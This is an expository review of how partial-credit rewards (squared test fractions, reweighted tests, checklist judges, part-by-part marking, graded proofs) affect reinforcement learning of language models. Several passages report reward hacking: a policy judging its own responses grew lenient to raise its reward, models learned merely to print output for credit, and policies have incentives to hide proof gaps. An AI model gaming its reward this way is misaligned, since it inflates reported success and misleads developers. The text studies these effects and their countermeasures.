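They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 4,500 competition problems and about 4,200 prompts to revise one of its own earlier attempts. The table shows its single-attempt accuracy, in per cent, on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

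| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| All tests passed | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Share of tests before the first failure | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Square of that share | 70.4 | 61.6 |

The three rewards ranked in the same order when the model could revise its program up to 15 times, although the untrained model then did slightly better than the one trained on the all-tests reward. Fu and colleagues argue that squaring the fraction of tests passed discourages a policy from passing only a few tests, because each additional pass adds more reward than the one before. With ten tests, going from one pass to two adds 0.03, and going from nine to ten adds 0.19.

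Squaring changes little when no program in the group is correct. For scores of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.6, the two partly correct programs get GRPO advantages of +0.62 and +1.32, so both still gain probability. It makes more difference once a correct program appears. If a correct program replaces one of the zeros, the advantages are:

| Reward | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.6 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
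| All tests passed | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Unsquared score | −1.47 | −0.07 | +0.21 | +1.33 |
| Squared score | −1.09 | −0.41 | −0.12 | +1.62 |

The unsquared score still reinforces a program that passes 60% of the tests, along with the correct one, while the squared score suppresses it. Squaring therefore comes close to the all-tests reward when there is a correct program to learn from, but still gives a signal when there is none. This effect of a convex scale may explain why the squared score did best.

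The all-tests run, which used a binary reward, is a weak baseline for this comparison because it barely improved on the untrained model. Fu and colleagues attribute its failure to problems that the model never solved during training. These always earned a reward of zero, so the model could not learn from them.

They also tested the model trained with the squared reward on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which gives partial credit for subtasks and counts the best of several submissions. With 50 submissions per problem, the score rose from 90 to 109 out of 600.

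### Giving rare successes more weight

Counting all tests equally also causes a problem, because test suites contain many easy tests. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled programs from Qwen3-8B for problems in TACO, a collection of competition problems. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy enough that over 80% of the programs passed each one.

The paper illustrates the problem with a suite of 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. Scored by the fraction of tests passed, the first program gets 0.82 and the second gets 0.50. Giving each easy test less weight isn't enough if there are many of them. With weights of 0.15 for an easy test and 0.67 for a hard one, the first program still leads by 13.5 to 10.85.

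Their method, VeRPO, also divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty. It measures difficulty by the share of sampled programs that pass the test, so the weights change as the policy improves. In the example, an easy test is now worth 0.0015 and a hard one 0.067. The second program now scores higher, 0.41 to 0.135.

Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to easy tests inflating the group's average score, but this explanation is incomplete. A test that every program passes raises all the scores equally, and subtracting the average removes its effect. The bias comes from tests that most programs pass but some fail, because each creates a small difference between the programs' scores and there are many such tests.

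VeRPO adds a second reward for passing every test, so that a fully correct program receives a clearly higher reward than a partly correct one. In the main experiments, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. The table gives pass@1 in per cent on three benchmarks. The "adjusted" reward is smaller for solutions that need more attempts, and its advantages are calculated without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

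| Reward | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests passed, ordinary GRPO | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Test fraction alone | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Reweighted tests alone | 45.2 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| All tests passed, adjusted | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Adjusted, plus test fraction | 44.3 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Adjusted, plus reweighted tests (VeRPO) | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

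On Codeforces, VeRPO beat ordinary GRPO by 8.8 points, the largest gain in the study. About three of these points came from the adjustments, which are unrelated to partial credit, and nearly six came from the reweighted tests. Adding the plain test fraction to the adjusted reward raised the score by only one point, and the fraction on its own did worse than ordinary GRPO on this benchmark.

VeRPO beat GRPO by an average of 3.1 points over six benchmark scores when both had four attempts, but by only 1.3 points when both had one. A partly correct program may be more useful when the model can see which tests failed and try again.

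### Why the programming studies disagree

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that rewarding the fraction of tests passed worked no better than rewarding only programs that passed every test. The clear gains came from rewards that squared the score or gave more weight to rarely passed tests. Only Fu and colleagues got a gain from an unsquared score, which counted the tests passed before the first failure.

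Giving hard tests more weight does not reliably improve results by itself. Li and colleagues tried it and gained nothing, though they fixed the weights in advance from the results of three models and kept no separate reward for a correct program. VeRPO recalculates the weights from the policy's current programs and corrects for the number of tests at each level of difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that weighting by difficulty alone, without that correction, beat ordinary GRPO by 3.6 points on Codeforces but did worse than GRPO on three of four other benchmarks.

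Partial credit probably also helps more when the binary reward leaves more signal unused. In Wang and colleagues' runs with several attempts, 60% to 70% of the groups gave no signal under the all-tests reward, and VeRPO cut this to less than 25%. Fu and colleagues' binary run learned almost nothing. By contrast, the distilled model that Li and colleagues trained on the all-tests reward solved 77% of its training problems at least once, which left less for partial credit to add.

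The studies also measure different things. Li and colleagues found the most consistent harm in pass@16, while the gains from squaring and from VeRPO are in the accuracy of a single final program, a measure that could miss a loss of coverage. Several of the differences are small enough for chance to matter. Two repeat runs in *Agnostics* with the same reward and settings differed by 1.7 points, which is as large as many of the effects in these tables.

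### Checklists for instructions

Many requests have several requirements and no single correct answer. In an example from *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), the response must consist of three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. One language model writes the checklist of requirements before training begins, and another judges each item during training.

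Partial credit is also used here to make the judge more reliable. Dash and colleagues compared a judge that gives one verdict on the whole response with the same judge checking each requirement separately. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the single verdict accepted 47.7% of the fully correct responses and 33.8% of the others. When the judge checked each requirement, it approved 87.3% of those the response met and 28.3% of those the response did not meet. Net discrimination, the first rate minus the second, rose from 0.14 to 0.59.

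The price is that an incomplete response now earns something even from a perfect judge. Dash and colleagues treat full compliance as the goal and compare the two rewards by their average squared distance from it, which also determines how far the resulting update is from the ideal one. With their measured error rates, a three-item checklist and independent errors, these distances are:

| Requirements met | Single verdict | Checklist |
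|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The checklist is far better than the single verdict at recognising a complete response and worse only on the near miss. The single verdict may also do worse on near misses than the table implies, since the table uses the same error rate for every incomplete response. A longer checklist reduces the random part of the error but not the credit given for incomplete work. If the judge often makes the same mistake on several items, the random part shrinks more slowly.

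To test the method, Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a model from the company Cohere, on 56,339 prompts whose requirements a program could check. They kept the program out of training and used it only to evaluate the trained model. On IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, the model's score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with the 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training directly on the program's results instead raised the score to 88.9%.

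The quality of the checklist mattered as much as the quality of the judge. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the trained model scored 75.1% with checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. When the untrained policy served as the judge, training did not improve the score, even with DeepSeek-R1's checklists.

Dash and colleagues also let the policy judge its own responses during training. The policy raised its reward by judging more leniently, until it approved nearly every item, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. To counter this, they also trained it on items with known verdicts and penalised approvals on responses that failed overall. With these measures, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps.

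Checklists of this kind are often called rubrics. The best-known work on them is *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues, who had language models write weighted criteria for questions in medicine and science. They compared adding up separate verdicts on the criteria with giving the whole rubric to a judge that returns one overall score. The overall score generally worked better. This is consistent with the results on Command R7B, because the judge that did badly there had no list of requirements. Rubrics may help largely by specifying what the judge should look for.

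### Questions with several parts

Exam questions often have parts that a marker can grade separately. *StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, trains a model to solve such questions in science and mathematics, many of them with diagrams. A second model compares each part of the answer with a reference answer and marks it 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of these marks. A response that solves three of four parts earns 0.75 instead of 0.

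The ByteDance team trained this marker on more than 200,000 examples, and it agreed with human experts 96.8% of the time. It accepts answers that are equivalent in meaning or mathematical value, which makes more questions usable for training. In the team's sample of real exams, 37% of the questions were too open-ended or too complicated for a simple check.

The finished model had the best published results on six of twelve public benchmarks at the time. These results are weak evidence about the effect of partial credit alone, because the team also fine-tuned the model on more than 50,000 worked solutions and selected difficult problems for the reinforcement learning stage. A fair test would compare it with the same model trained on the same questions, with 1 point for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else.

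Splitting a question into parts can increase the average reward for guessing. *StructVRM* turns some multiple-choice questions into sets of true-or-false statements, partly to stop the policy from exploiting the format. A random answer to a question with four options would be right one time in four. If the question becomes four statements, random answers earn 0.5 on average under partial credit, although they earn full marks only one time in 16. The policy still gains by working out each statement, but luck contributes a good deal to its rewards.

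### Proofs

Unlike a final answer, a mathematical proof can be nearly right, with a sound plan but one unjustified step. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a language model as a verifier to grade proofs. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one that is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a serious gap.

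If a proof with a small gap earns half a mark, a policy that always leaves such a gap earns as much on average as one that writes a perfect proof half the time and nonsense otherwise. DeepSeek's design reduces the incentive to hide gaps by having the policy assess its own proof and basing part of its reward on the accuracy of that assessment. Admitting a gap therefore earns more than falsely claiming that the proof is rigorous. A model also checks whether the faults listed in the verifier's reports are real.

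DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and, with a large amount of test-time compute, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results show that training on graded proofs can work very well, but they don't isolate the effect of the half mark.

In formal proving, the policy writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. A single invalid step makes the proof fail, so the reward is binary. A developer can break a theorem into smaller lemmas and reward the policy for each one it proves, but each lemma still either passes or fails. The checker can't determine whether the proved lemmas bring the policy any closer to proving the theorem.

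Fu and colleagues describe systems that reward only complete formal proofs but still make use of failed ones. The model reads Lean's error messages, revises the proof and submits it again.

### When partial credit has helped

Partial credit has worked best where each part is useful on its own. If a user asks for three bullet points and a mention of Paris, a response that gets one of these right is more useful than one that gets neither. Solving a single subtask is also useful in a competition that awards points for it. A partly correct program is often useless, and giving it credit is then justified only if doing so leads to correct programs later.

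The effect of partial credit depends on how a policy can earn it. When models got credit for running without an error and printing some output, which takes no understanding of the problem, they soon learned to do only that. It is harder to pass a test by accident when most other attempts fail it. Before training, developers can check for credit that is too easy to earn by scoring a few worthless responses, such as an empty program or a fixed string. If any of these scores higher than the model's average real attempt, the policy is likely to learn to produce it.

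Partial credit produced the clearest gains in programming studies where the binary reward had left much of the training data unused. These studies also rewarded a correct program much more than a nearly correct one, either by squaring the fraction of tests passed or by adding a separate reward for passing every test. Where the policy already finds correct programs for most of its problems, the binary reward has done as well as partial credit or better, particularly for users who draw several samples.
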